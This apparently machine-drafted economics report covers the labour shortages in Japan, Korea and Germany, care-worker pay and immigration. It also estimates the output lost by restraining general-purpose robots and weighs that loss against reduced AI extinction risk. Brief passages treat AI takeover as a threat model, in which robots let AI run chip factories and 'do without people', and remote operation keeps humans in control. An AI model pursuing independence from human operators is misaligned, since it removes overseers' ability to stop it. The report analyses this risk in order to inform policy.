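Japan may have enough workers in 2040 but too many of them in office jobs. The economy ministry's first forecast, *「2040年に向けたシナリオ」の定量化と2040年の就業構造推計について* (2025), projected a shortage of 2.81 million production workers and a surplus of 2.14 million office workers. A revision, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), reduced the projected shortage and doubled the projected surplus. All figures in the table are in millions.

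| | Employed in 2022 | Needed in 2040 | Expected in 2040 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Professional and technical workers | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |
| On-site workers | 36.37 | 32.83 | 30.23 | −2.60 |
| Production workers (included in on-site) | 8.35 | 7.31 | 5.25 | −2.06 |

The ministry's estimate of how many workers will be needed assumes an ambitious scenario in which yearly investment reaches ¥200 trillion and the economy grows 1.7% a year after inflation. Without new industrial policy, the ministry expects growth of only 0.1%, which would presumably require far fewer factory workers. Its estimate of how many workers will be available extends recent trends in the jobs people take. It therefore ignores whether better factory pay would change those trends, which economists would look at first. In the ambitious scenario,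 factories will need a million fewer production workers than in 2022. The ministry still projects a shortage because it expects the number of people doing that work to fall three times as fast.

The forecast also assumes that AI, robots and retraining will stand in for about 2 million workers. The ministry doesn't give separate figures for the three. Most of the robots would probably be specialized, but restraining general-purpose robots would put some of that contribution at risk.

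Few payroll clerks will retrain as machinists at 52, but they may not have to, because offices could shrink enough by hiring fewer young people. If an office career lasts 40 years, about 6.5 million of the 14.55 million office workers will retire by 2040, and offices need to lose only about 4.2 million. Factories would then have to attract about 115,000 more people a year than current trends suggest. Schooling and geography are both obstacles. The ministry expects 910,000 too few graduates of technical high schools and 760,000 too many university graduates in the humanities and social sciences. Greater Tokyo would have 1.93 million more workers than it needs, while the rest of the Kanto region around it would lack 890,000.

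Faster progress in AI would push more people out of office work. In the June 2026 version of the forecast, the ministry considers a case in which Japan needs only 6.8 million office workers. Retirement alone would not reduce their number that far, so more than a million people would have to leave in mid-career. The ministry treats this case as uncertain, but AI has been improving fast enough to make it quite plausible. Restraint would apply to robots but not to office software, so former office workers could become one of the largest sources of labor for care homes and factories. They may not take those jobs, however, since changes of occupation in Japan have become more common only in a few kinds of work, such as carrying, cleaning and security.

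### What higher care pay has achieved

Since 2009, Japan has repeatedly raised the fees it pays care providers, or added subsidies, on condition that they spend the money on wages. Average monthly pay for full-time care workers, including bonuses, rose 19%, from ¥255,000 in 2008 to ¥303,000 in 2024, compared with 7% for all industries. Care workers still earned 21% less than the average.

The raises that the health ministry credits to its eight rounds of support add up to about ¥100,000 a month, twice the actual increase in average pay. One likely reason is that the ministry's surveys can include ordinary seniority raises. The 2024 survey, for example, compared the pay of people who were at the same workplace in both years. Lower-paid newcomers also hold down the average.

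Higher pay seems to have helped more with keeping care workers than with hiring them. The share who left their jobs each year fell from 21.6% in fiscal 2007 to 12.4% in fiscal 2024, below the average for all industries. But annual hiring also fell, from 27.4% of staff to 14.3%. Pay may explain only part of the drop in departures, since other things changed over those years too. Asked why they left their last care job, 25% of care workers mention relations with colleagues and only 16% mention low income.

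Kondo's study is the best test of what happens when the government pays providers more. In 2012, a revision of regional premiums changed the price of home-visit care by −2.8% to +4.2%, depending on the municipality. Kondo compared municipalities in 16 prefectures from 2009 to 2014. Where prices rose, providers received more money, but employment, monthly earnings and hours didn't increase. There were only hints of higher bonuses a year later. Because pay hardly moved, the study can't show how workers respond to pay, though it does show that a fee increase without conditions may never reach them. An earlier study of Tokyo by Ueno and Hamaaki did find higher bonuses and lower turnover after a year.

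Raising hourly pay can reduce the hours of care provided. Many home helpers in Japan are married women who keep their yearly income low enough to avoid owing tax or having to pay for their own social insurance. Someone who stays under ¥1.3 million can work 1,083 hours a year at ¥1,200 an hour but only 1,000 at ¥1,300. The economist Wataru Suzuki estimated in *パートタイム介護労働者の労働供給行動*, using a survey from fiscal 2006, that a 3% raise would lead part-time care workers to work 1.2% to 1.5% less. The estimate covers only people already in the job, so it leaves out anyone the raise might attract. Japan has since raised the income tax threshold, which should weaken the effect. Changing the insurance threshold might increase home helpers' hours more than a raise would.

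The health ministry's 2024 white paper compared care providers with one another. Among those that were adequately staffed or only slightly short, paying at least 10% more than similar providers was associated with having enough staff. Among those with severe shortages, pay made no clear difference, while equipment such as bath aids and wheelchair lifts seemed to help. The white paper warns that cause and effect may run the other way, since a provider desperate for staff may raise its pay. A provider can also draw staff from its neighbors by paying more than they do, but that advantage would disappear if they all raised pay equally.

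Germany has raised elder-care pay much more than Japan has. Yamamoto and colleagues cite official figures showing that median full-time pay in the sector rose 61.6% between 2014 and 2024. Prices rose by about a quarter, so the real gain was nearly 30%. Yet the shortage continued, and they conclude that economic incentives alone can't solve it.

Without the raises, the shortage might have been much worse, because the number of Germans officially in need of care roughly doubled over the same decade. Still, Germany's experience shows that a large raise isn't enough when demand grows that fast. German care insurance covers only part of the cost of a nursing home, so residents and their families have paid for much of the wage increase.

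### Women, older people and migrants

A country can also recruit people who aren't working or who want to work more. About 4.6 million people in Japan say they want a job but aren't looking for one. Many are unavailable, including about 1.3 million who cite illness, injury or old age, and about 600,000 women under 60 who cite childbirth or caring for children or sick relatives. Better care services might free some of these women to work, and their extra labor would offset part of the cost of hiring care workers.

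Longer hours for some workers could be offset by shorter hours for others. Around 3 million Japanese workers, many of them women in part-time jobs, would like to work more. If each worked five more hours a week, they would add the equivalent of about 375,000 full-time workers. But 7.5 million people want to work less, and if each cut two hours a week, that would cancel the gain.

Later retirement has already helped Japan a great deal. Its employment rate for older people is the third highest among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, after Korea and Iceland. About 74% of Japanese people aged 60 to 64 have jobs, but only about 54% of those aged 65 to 69 do. Closing that gap would add roughly 1.5 million workers. Many could work in a shop or serve meals in a nursing home, but fewer could lift residents or carry plasterboard. Korea has more room to raise employment overall. According to The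 Asia Business Daily's *Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030*, it would have 1.22 million more people in work if participation matched Japan's. That is less than a fifth of the expected fall in its working-age population by 2040.

**Immigration** could add the most people, where voters accept it. Researchers at Japan's international aid agency, JICA, expect 5.91 million foreigners to be working in Japan in 2040 at the current pace, more than twice as many as in 2025. That would still be almost a million fewer than the government's growth target requires, the Japan Times (2024) reports. Subtracting these people from the shortages in the economy ministry's table would be a mistake, because the ministry's workforce figures already include foreigners.

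Japan's first routes for foreign care workers brought in few people. bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, blames the uncertainty that workers and employers faced, above all over a national exam in Japanese that workers must take within four years. Later routes are easier. From April 2027, a new system of three-year training jobs will also replace Japan's much-criticized trainee program. Trainees have generally had to stay with one employer, which gives that employer great power over their pay. The new system will let them move to another employer in the same field after one or two years if they meet conditions such as passing language and skills tests. Being able to move should raise their wages, though rural employers may lose them to the cities.

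In Korea, immigration and the argument about wages are closely connected. The Bank of Korea study that forecast a huge shortage of care workers also suggested hiring foreigners for less than the normal minimum wage. If only workers who accept less than the legal minimum can end the shortage, it is partly a shortage of cheap care. Korea has also cut its main quota for foreign workers in factories, farms and other industries from 165,000 in 2024 to 80,000 in 2026, partly because employers weren't filling all the places.

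Germany recruits nurses and care workers from countries including the Philippines, India, Tunisia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Bertelsmann Foundation estimated in 2024 that Germany would need about 288,000 more immigrants than emigrants every year until 2040 to keep its workforce from shrinking badly.

The supply of willing migrants may not grow to match demand. Bosnia's own population is old and shrinking, and women in Vietnam, Japan's largest source of foreign workers, now have fewer than two children on average. The wage gap between Japan and the countries that send it workers is also narrowing. Slow growth in those countries can also reduce migration. JICA more than doubled its estimate of Japan's worker shortfall after growth in Vietnam, Myanmar and Cambodia was slower than expected, presumably because poorer families can't afford to send someone abroad. A nurse who moves from Sarajevo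 to Stuttgart may be much better off, but Sarajevo then has one fewer nurse to care for its own old people.

### What it would cost to pay more

Japanese care workers would need a raise of ¥83,000 a month, or 27%, to match the average pay for all industries. Japan also wants 27% more care workers by 2040. Assuming the workforce would otherwise stay the same size, the raise would close that gap if each 1% increase in relative pay attracted 1% more workers, but only half of it if each 1% attracted 0.5% more. Both outcomes are consistent with the American studies, but young people have until 2040 to choose and train for the job, so the response should be much larger than the short-term one Staiger and colleagues measured.

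Giving that raise to the equivalent of 1.63 million full-time workers would cost about ¥1.6 trillion a year, before employers' social insurance contributions. Employing the equivalent of 430,000 more at the new rate would cost another ¥2 trillion. The total of ¥3.6 trillion is almost a third of what Japan now spends on long-term care and a little over 0.5% of its GDP. Taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums would cover most of it.

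By this calculation, each additional full-time worker costs ¥8.4 million a year. The humanoid AIREC would cost ¥2 million a year before maintenance, or about ¥3.3 million for the same amount of work if it did 60% of a care worker's job. A finance ministry would clearly prefer the robot, but ¥1.6 trillion of the cost of higher pay is a transfer from taxpayers, insured people and care users to low-paid workers. The country loses only what the additional care workers would have produced in other jobs.

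The shortage of care workers in towns and cities is therefore the one that higher pay has the best chance of ending. In remote areas, pay would also have to cover long journeys, and there may be hardly anyone left to hire. Factories that export can't raise prices much without losing customers to foreign rivals, so if they had to pay far higher wages, some production would probably move abroad. Construction and trucking recruit many of the same people, so a raise in one would draw some workers away from the other. Across the economy, higher wages can bring some people out of retirement or persuade people to work longer hours, but they mostly affect which employers are short of workers.

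Higher wages also lead employers to buy machines, as American tomato growers did after they lost their Mexican workers. If general-purpose robots were restrained, employers would not have that option for jobs that only they could automate, such as fitting pipes in an old bathroom. Wages in those jobs would have to keep rising until enough people took up the trade or enough customers gave up on the repair.

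## How large are the growth and fiscal losses from doing without robots?

Since higher wages add few workers overall, a country that loses millions of workers and does without robots will produce less than it could have. The size of the loss depends on how many robots it would have had, how much work each would have done and how long the restraint lasted.

### Adding robots to a production function

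Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of capital and labor into total output. A simple one with robots in it is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(*a*) × (*L* + *R*)^(1 − *a*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and ordinary machines, *L* is the number of workers, *R* is the number of robots in worker-equivalents, and *A* is everything else that makes an economy productive. The exponent *a* is capital owners' share of income. Adding *R* to *L* assumes that robot labor can replace human labor perfectly.

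Suppose an economy has 65 million workers, roughly as many as Japan, and *a* is 0.4. It adds 10 million robots, the number Japan hopes to have by 2040, and each does half of a worker's job. *R* is then 5 million, so the labor supply rises from 65 million to 70 million, or by 7.7%. Output rises by a factor of (70 ÷ 65)^0.6, which is 1.045, or 4.5%. It grows less than labor because the robots have to share the existing buildings and machines. If firms invest until each unit of labor has as much equipment as before, output also rises by 7.7%.

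The half-worker figure is a guess, and the answer is almost proportional to it.

| Share of a worker's job each robot does | Output gain, other capital fixed | Output gain after firms invest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| 2 (working two or three shifts) | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most humanoids sold so far would perform at or below the level in the first row. The half-worker row would apply if robots could do everything about as well as factory trials suggest they can move bins.

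These gains also don't subtract the cost of the robots. At ¥10 million each, the expected starting price of the care humanoid AIREC, 10 million robots that lasted five years would cost ¥20 trillion a year, or about 3% of Japan's GDP. That would reduce the gain from 4.5% of GDP to about 1.4%. At ¥2 million each, nearly all of the gain would remain. The loss from restraint therefore depends about as much on the robots' price as on their skill.

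Still, 5 million worker-equivalents is more than the 4.1 million workers Japan's economy ministry expects the country to lose between 2022 and 2040.

### How much growth aging takes away

Gruss, Huang and colleagues (2025), writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), project that the world economy will grow 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly in 2025–50 than in 2016–18. Demographic change accounts for almost three-quarters of the slowdown. They expect Japan's economy to shrink and China's growth to fall by 2.7 points, partly because China has less room left to catch up with richer economies.

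Their model leaves out automation, so it measures the gap robots could help fill but not how much of it they would fill. It does include some alternatives to robots. If older people stayed healthier and retired later, and more women took jobs, world growth would be about 0.6 percentage points higher through 2050, offsetting nearly three-quarters of the demographic drag. Japan, where many older people already work, has less to gain from later retirement.

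Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) expect annual growth in GDP per head across the mostly rich countries of the OECD to fall from 1.0% to 0.6% in 2024–60. By 2060, GDP per head would be 14% lower than if labor had kept growing as it did before. Korea and Germany are among the countries that would lose at least one percentage point of growth a year, leaving GDP per head at least 30% lower. These estimates probably exaggerate the damage from aging, since the share of people with jobs couldn't have kept rising indefinitely as it did from 2006 to 2019. Pogliotti, in *OECD Report*, gives a 22% fall in Italian GDP per head by 2060, but much of this comes from assuming that Italian productivity will keep falling.

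To make up a 14% loss, the economy in the example would need about 21 million robots, each doing half a worker's work, plus the equipment for them to work with. That is twice Japan's target for robots. Bassanini and colleagues doubt that higher productivity alone can make up such a loss. They point out that the spread of computers in the 1990s didn't stop the long slowdown in productivity growth in continental Europe and much of Asia.

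Korea has the most detailed estimates. According to Global Issues' *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn’t Have to Be Economic Destiny* (2025), the IMF expects aging to shrink the Korean labor force by more than a quarter by 2050 and to slow potential growth by 0.67 points a year. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming the Future*, put the loss at 16.5% of output between 2023 and 2050, which matches a slowdown of 0.67 points a year. They also estimate that AI could raise Korean output by 4.2% to 12.6%. The top figure assumes that AI replaces people in some jobs, helps them in others and makes the whole economy more productive. In that case output would fall by only 5.9%, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?*.

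Korea would keep nearly all of those gains, 4.2% to 12.6%, if it restrained robots, because the restraint would not apply to office software. Chang and colleagues base their estimate on how closely AI's abilities match the skills each occupation needs, and about half of Korean jobs, including most manual ones, score low. Korea would lose whatever robots could add in those low-scoring jobs, which the estimate barely covers.

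Their figures date from January 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that even 12.6% may be too low in the long run. But companies take time to turn a new tool into output. A June 2026 Bank of Korea study, reported in Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*, found that AI had cut working time in Korea by 3.9% without a matching gain in productivity.

### What industrial robots have added

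Economists have decades of data on industrial robots but disagree widely about how much they have added to growth. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To isolate the effect of robots from other reasons for an industry's success, they predicted its robot use from the share of its 1980 working hours spent on jobs that robots could later do. Their summary on Robohub, *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, puts the contribution at 0.37 percentage points of GDP growth a year, more than a tenth of all growth in that period.

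Cette, Spiezia and Nobile, in *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, used two methods to estimate how much robots add to growth. The first starts from the price of robots and calculates what firms in effect pay each year to use them. The second uses Graetz and Michaels' estimate of how productivity rises with the number of robots. For Germany in 2005–22, the first method gives 0.004 percentage points of growth a year and the second gives 0.57. The second covers more channels, but its result is still about 40 times as large on the one channel that both measure.

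Neither estimate is believable as it stands. An extra 0.57 points of growth a year for 17 years would have made German GDP about 10% higher. Germany had about 260,000 industrial robots in 2022, so each would have added roughly €1.5 million a year, although Cette and colleagues value a robot at no more than about $100,000. The low estimate implies only about €9,000 a year per robot, little more than the cost of using one. If a typical robot does the work of two or three people who cost €45 an hour, Germany's robots together add a little over 1% of GDP. That rough figure lies between the two estimates and seems more plausible than either.

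Later research has also lowered Graetz and Michaels' high estimate. Cette and colleagues cite one study that roughly halves the effect by leaving out industries that hardly use robots, and another in which it falls by more than half in the following decade.

Robots raise growth only while their number is rising relative to hours worked. Once that ratio levels off, the economy keeps the extra output but gets no further growth from them. By the second method, robots added 0.78 points a year to Japan's growth between 1975 and 1995 but nothing in 2005–22, even though Japan still had more robots per hour worked than almost any other country. Cette, Devillard and Spiezia (2023) also found that the gains came in waves, first in Germany and Japan, then in France and Italy, and after 2005 in Eastern Europe. General-purpose robots may well produce another wave, and a temporary restraint would postpone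 it.

### What banks and robot makers forecast

Humanoids have no comparable record, only forecasts. In 2024 Goldman Sachs predicted yearly sales of $38 billion by 2035. A year later Morgan Stanley predicted $5 trillion by 2050, with more than a billion humanoids in use. Sales would have to grow 38% a year for fifteen years to get from the first figure to the second. Elon Musk has suggested that Tesla's humanoid alone could bring in more than $10 trillion.

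Musk wants to sell humanoids, and banks earn fees when robot companies raise money, so both have an incentive to be optimistic. Another problem is that the forecasts estimate sales, which are what buyers pay for robots, whereas the loss from restraint is the value of the robots' work minus that payment. A $5 trillion market could bring a small net benefit if the robots were expensive and mediocre, or an enormous one if they were cheap and good.

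### Robots don't pay pension contributions

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than other income, largely through contributions to pension, health and care insurance. In the production function, adding 5 million worker-equivalents of robot labor to 65 million workers raises output by 4.5% but lowers wages by 2.9%, because labor becomes less scarce. The workers' share of income drops from 60% to 56%. Contributions set at a fixed percentage of pay would also fall by 2.9%, despite the higher output.

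A government that takes 30% of wages and 15% of all other income would gain only 1.7% in revenue, or about 0.4% of GDP. Even that gain would disappear if robot owners could deduct the cost of machines priced like AIREC from their taxable profits. After firms had invested in more equipment, wages would return to their old level and revenue would improve. Taxes on spending would also help, because robot owners would pay them too.

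*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reports a better result for workers. Its model determines wages, interest rates, saving and output together, and lets people choose how many children to have. It treats AI equipment as a separate kind of capital that replaces workers in some tasks and makes them more productive in others. With other capital and working hours held constant, 10% more AI equipment raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, while labor's share of income falls by about 1%. Payroll contributions would grow, but only a quarter as fast as output.

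The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how easily firms can swap people for machines. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect replacements, as in the simple production function. Yango sets it at 2. In that model, wages fall only if the elasticity exceeds 1 ÷ *a*, which is about 3 with Yango's figures. The elasticity may be below that threshold for AI in general, but it could easily be above it for a robot built specifically to do a porter's job. Either way, an economy that restrained robots would give up less public revenue than output.

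Spending is the harder side of the budget. Pension Policy International's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* reports that by 2050 OECD countries will have 52 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64, up from 33 in 2025, and that Korea's number will rise by almost 50. The OECD expects yearly spending on pensions and health to rise by 3% of GDP by 2060 (Accounting Times' *Late retirement increasingly likely as populations age, OECD warns*). The Bank of Korea expects pensions and medical care to cost 20% of Korea's GDP by 2050 (Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032*).

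If output were 4.5% higher and Korea spent the same amount, that spending would fall from 20% to 19.1% of GDP. But spending would probably rise with incomes. German pensions, for example, follow wages, and hospitals have to pay nurses enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs. Governments with large debts could also face higher interest rates. Yango finds that AI raises the return on capital while longer lives lower it, and Gruss and colleagues accept that automation could push rates up. For Japan, whose public debt is about twice its GDP, a small rise in rates could cancel much of the fiscal benefit of growth.

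**Care insurance** offers governments the largest potential savings per robot. If robots at AIREC's price filled Japan's gap in care workers, the country would spend about ¥2.2 trillion a year less, before maintenance, than if it filled the gap by raising pay. That saving is about 0.3% of GDP, even though the robots would do less than a tenth of the work of those in the production-function example. Most of it would come from not giving care workers the raise.

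### Fewer disability claims

Robots may also save public money by reducing the physical strain that leads workers to claim disability benefits. In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) compared how applications for these benefits changed between 2004 and 2016 across US local labor markets. An area might gain robots because its factories were thriving, which would also keep people off benefits. They therefore predicted each area's increase in robots using its 1970 mix of industries and the earlier spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

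Each extra robot per 1,000 workers cut applications for disability benefits by about 8 a year per 100,000 working-age residents. The drop was largest among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose in the areas that added robots. Nationwide, there were about 35,000 fewer applications a year, which would have committed the government to $3.4 billion in future disability and medical payments. That saving is about $17,000 per robot per year, and studies of automation usually leave it out.

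The finding is mostly about car plants, which took 81% of the new robots. The study covers nineteen industries, but they influence its results so unevenly that it provides about as much information as a study of two. That makes it a weak guide to nursing homes, even though lifting injures care workers too. Research elsewhere is mixed. Altindag and colleagues cite a study in which robots reduced injury claims in Korea and another in which they increased sick leave in Norwegian factories. All of these robots were specialized, so restraining general-purpose robots would not affect them.

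### Five years late or never

Permanent restraint would reduce the example economy's output by 4.5% every year. With a five-year delay, it would lose about 22% of one year's output in total, even if the robots would have arrived gradually. If their number would have climbed steadily from zero in 2030 to 10 million in 2040, starting the same climb in 2035 would forgo 50 million robot-years of work. That equals the loss from removing all 10 million for five years, but it would come later, mostly between 2033 and 2042.

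Some losses might outlast the delay. Losing revenue worth 0.4% of GDP a year would add to public debt, but only by about 2% of GDP over five years. The loss of local services could matter more. Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *How an Economy Shrinks in Space*, find that each industry needs a city of a certain minimum size. Bakeries and funeral services, for example, need about 30,000 people. A small city that shrinks can fall below many thresholds at once. Among industries that disappeared from Japanese cities of 10,000 to 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021, 26% left no related industry behind, so the workers had no similar local job to move to, compared with 1% in cities of more than a million. Many young people then leave for Tokyo, and the city shrinks further.

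This is a weaker case against a short delay than it sounds, because Ogawa and Mori find that these places lack customers. They conclude that subsidizing jobs doesn't bring an industry back once a city is too small for it. Robots would probably do no better, since they don't add customers. Delay could do lasting harm where customers remain and only staff are missing, as when a home-help agency closes and its clients move in with their children in the city. Nobody seems to have counted how many closures are of that kind.

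### The break-even test

Restraint pays for itself, in purely economic terms, if

Δ*p* × *S* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, *S* is the share of all future value that the catastrophe would destroy, and *C* is the share of the value of future output that restraint gives up.

To find *C*, we express future output in today's terms using the net discount rate, which is the rate at which people discount the future minus the rate at which the economy grows. At a net rate of 3%, all future output is worth 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 years of current output. Losing 4.5% of output for five years costs 22.5% of one year's output, or 0.68% of the total. Discounting the later years of the delay reduces that to 0.62%. If the catastrophe is human extinction and *S* is 1, five years of restraint breaks even when it cuts the probability of catastrophe by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 percentage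 points, for example from 5% to about 4.4%. If the catastrophe would destroy only half of future value, the cut has to be twice as large.

The table gives the break-even cut in percentage points for extinction.

| Output lost each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4.5% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 9.0% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

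A lower discount rate favors restraint because it gives more weight to the distant future that extinction would wipe out. At a net rate of 1%, the 0.6 falls to 0.2.

This test values people only by what they produce, which is less than they would pay to stay alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. By that standard, cutting the risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points would justify losing 22.5% of a year's output, even without counting future generations. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. His model also has cases where spending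 on safety isn't worthwhile, mainly when the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it.

Whether restraint could plausibly cut existential risk by 0.6 points depends on how large the risk is and how much of it requires robots. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If it is 5%, restraint would have to eliminate about an eighth of it. But many of the possible catastrophes don't require robots. If only a quarter of the risk depends on AI having general-purpose robots, restraint would have to eliminate about half of that quarter.

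Restraint might also postpone a catastrophe without preventing it. Everyone would then gain five more years but would be 4.5% poorer for five years. If the two periods are close together, the discount rate hardly matters, and restraint breaks even when it has about a 4.5% chance of postponing a catastrophe, a much higher threshold than 0.6 points.

### What would move the threshold

**Explosive growth** would raise it most. If robots could double output, a five-year delay would give up half of what the economy could have produced in those years, and restraint would need to cut the probability of extinction by about 7 points. The scenario behind Plan A has much faster growth. Cotra and Piper, in *The costs of caution*, add that progress driven by AI could save countless lives, so delay may lead to deaths as well as lost money. If only robots were restrained, AI could still design drugs and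 much of that progress would continue, but laboratory tests of those drugs could be slower.

However, the danger would probably rise along with the threshold. Robots that can double an economy's output can also run chip factories, so AI could do without people soonest in the same world where restraint would give up the most output. As people grow richer, extra income also matters less to them and they value their own lives more. For both reasons, explosive growth weakens the case for restraint by less than the 7 points imply.

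Slow adoption would lower the threshold. If the 10 million robots each did a tenth of a job, the threshold for a five-year delay would be about 0.1 points. But robots that weak would also be of little use to an AI, so the safety gain would shrink.

Finally, a country that restrains robots alone bears the loss itself but shares the added safety with every other country. Japan produces about 4% of the world's output. If it alone gave up the robots in the example for five years, a cut in extinction risk of about 0.025 points would justify the cost for the world, but Japan would need the full 0.6 points to break even. A cut of 0.1 points would therefore be worthwhile for the world but not for Japan, and even 0.1 may be optimistic if other countries carried on without restraint. Under a treaty covering every country able to host the AI supply chain, each would again lose 4.5%, but each would also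 benefit from the others' restraint.

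## Can remotely operated robots fill jobs while humans stay in control?

A government could reduce the losses from restraining general-purpose robots by allowing them to work when people operate them remotely. Workers in Osaka or Manila could make the decisions for robots in a village nursing home that has nobody left to hire locally. AI would still need people to run a power plant, because the robots there would stop if their operators stopped working.

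Some operators wear a headset and steer every movement of the robot's arms. Others choose a goal, such as an object to pick up, and let software work out the motion. Others watch dozens of autonomous robots and take over when one gets stuck. Software does part of the job even under close control. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a seated operator drove a humanoid around a building site with foot pedals, while AI turned the pedal movements into steps.

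### Moving work and saving it

If each robot has its own operator and works as fast as a person on site, a nursing home that replaces ten care workers with ten robots needs ten operators. The work is done from somewhere else, but it takes just as many people. If the robots are slower, the same work takes more people.

In general, an hour of an operator's time replaces *N* × *e* hours of on-site work, where *N* is the number of robots per operator and *e* is a robot's speed relative to an on-site worker's. Remote operation saves labor only if *N* × *e* is greater than 1.

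| Robot's speed compared with a worker on site | 1 robot per operator | 5 robots | 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| A third | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| An eighteenth | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The columns for five and ten robots assume that the robots mostly run themselves, since nobody can steer ten at once.

Ali Pour and colleagues measured the two slowest speeds. Their operators took an average of 149 seconds to roll paint over a sheet of paper through the robot, compared with 47 by hand. Picking up a tool, carrying it about four meters and dropping it in a bin took 72 seconds through the robot, compared with 4 by hand. Every tool reached the bin, but a fifth of the painting attempts failed, mostly because the robot had a poor grip on the roller. Only two people took part, and the one with virtual reality experience was clearly faster, so practice would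 help.

Moving work can still be worthwhile for an aging country. Leaving aside the cost of the robot, an employer gains if the operator earns less than *e* times the local wage. Time zones also help with night work. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government has described shops that stay open all night because their operators live where it is daytime. When it is 2 a.m. in a Japanese nursing home, it is 2 p.m. in São Paulo, which has a large community of Japanese descent. An operator there would do some of what a migrant care worker does without leaving her family, but she would be no more available than a migrant to look after people in Brazil.

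Remote operation might also attract people who avoid manual jobs. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of respondents would consider leaving a job that required them to be on site full time. However, it notes that remote work keeps the machines in the country but doesn't by itself stop firms from moving production abroad.

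### Robots in Tokyo, operators in Manila

Most of the remotely operated machines now in use or on trial are specialized, so restraining general-purpose robots wouldn't affect them. They are still the best evidence of how remote operation works.

| | Robots per operator | Speed | Operators' pay | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-stocking arms, Tokyo shops | Up to 50 | Up to 1,800 drinks a day | $250–315 a month | About 4% of cases |
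| Building machines, Japanese trials | Several per cab | About 60% of a driver on board | Not reported | Not reported |
| Forklifts, Japanese warehouse trial | Not reported | Handles like a manned forklift, according to the company | Not reported | Always |
| Café robots, Tokyo | 1 | Not reported | ¥1,000 an hour in 2021 | Always |
| NEO home robot | Not disclosed | Minutes for simple chores | Not disclosed | For chores it hasn't learned |

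The drink-stocking arms come from a Tokyo company, Telexistence. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* excerpts a report by the magazine Rest of World, which found that about 60 people in a Manila office monitor robots in more than 300 Tokyo shops around the clock. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a headset and uses joysticks to help it recover the can. The founder of the company that employs these workers calls the arrangement a workaround for Japan's caution about immigration.

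Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* gives the pay figures. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* compares them with a Japanese minimum wage of nearly $2,400 a month, which looks like almost double the actual figure. At about ¥1,150 an hour, a 170-hour month pays under ¥200,000, or roughly $1,300, which is still four or five times what an operator earns.

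RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) gives a figure of 50 robots per operator. This can't be right if robots need help 4% of the time, as Slashdot reports, because 50 robots would then need two hours of help every hour. It is possible if robots need help with 4% of tasks, as RoboHorizon reports, and each rescue is quick. The actual ratio is probably lower. If 60 people work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any moment, so each would oversee about 21 robots, assuming one robot per shop.

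By the same calculation, each shop uses about 1.1 hours of operators' time a day. FamilyMart, one of the chains, told J-CAST ニュース that the robot cuts the time staff spend restocking drinks by about 70% (*ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で*, 2026). If restocking used to take two hours a day, the shop's staff would save 1.4 hours. After subtracting the operators' time, the system would save only about 20 minutes of human labor a day, and most of the financial gain would come from paying Manila wages. At 50 robots per operator, the saving would be nearly an hour.

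The robot is slow, at one drink every 48 seconds, but it never stops. Its main weakness is that clerks must still fill the stockroom shelf it takes drinks from. Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, collected online comments about the robot, most of them critical. One person who claimed to have worked with it said that it often broke down and that its floor rails could trip people. A franchise owner guessed that installation would cost ¥1.2 million, when many shops make less than ¥100,000 a month. Online comments are weak evidence, but *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) similarly argues that delivery robots shift work onto other people more than they remove it. FamilyMart will offer the robot from January 2027 to shops that want it, which will be a fairer test of whether owners think it pays.

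### Diggers, forklifts and coffee

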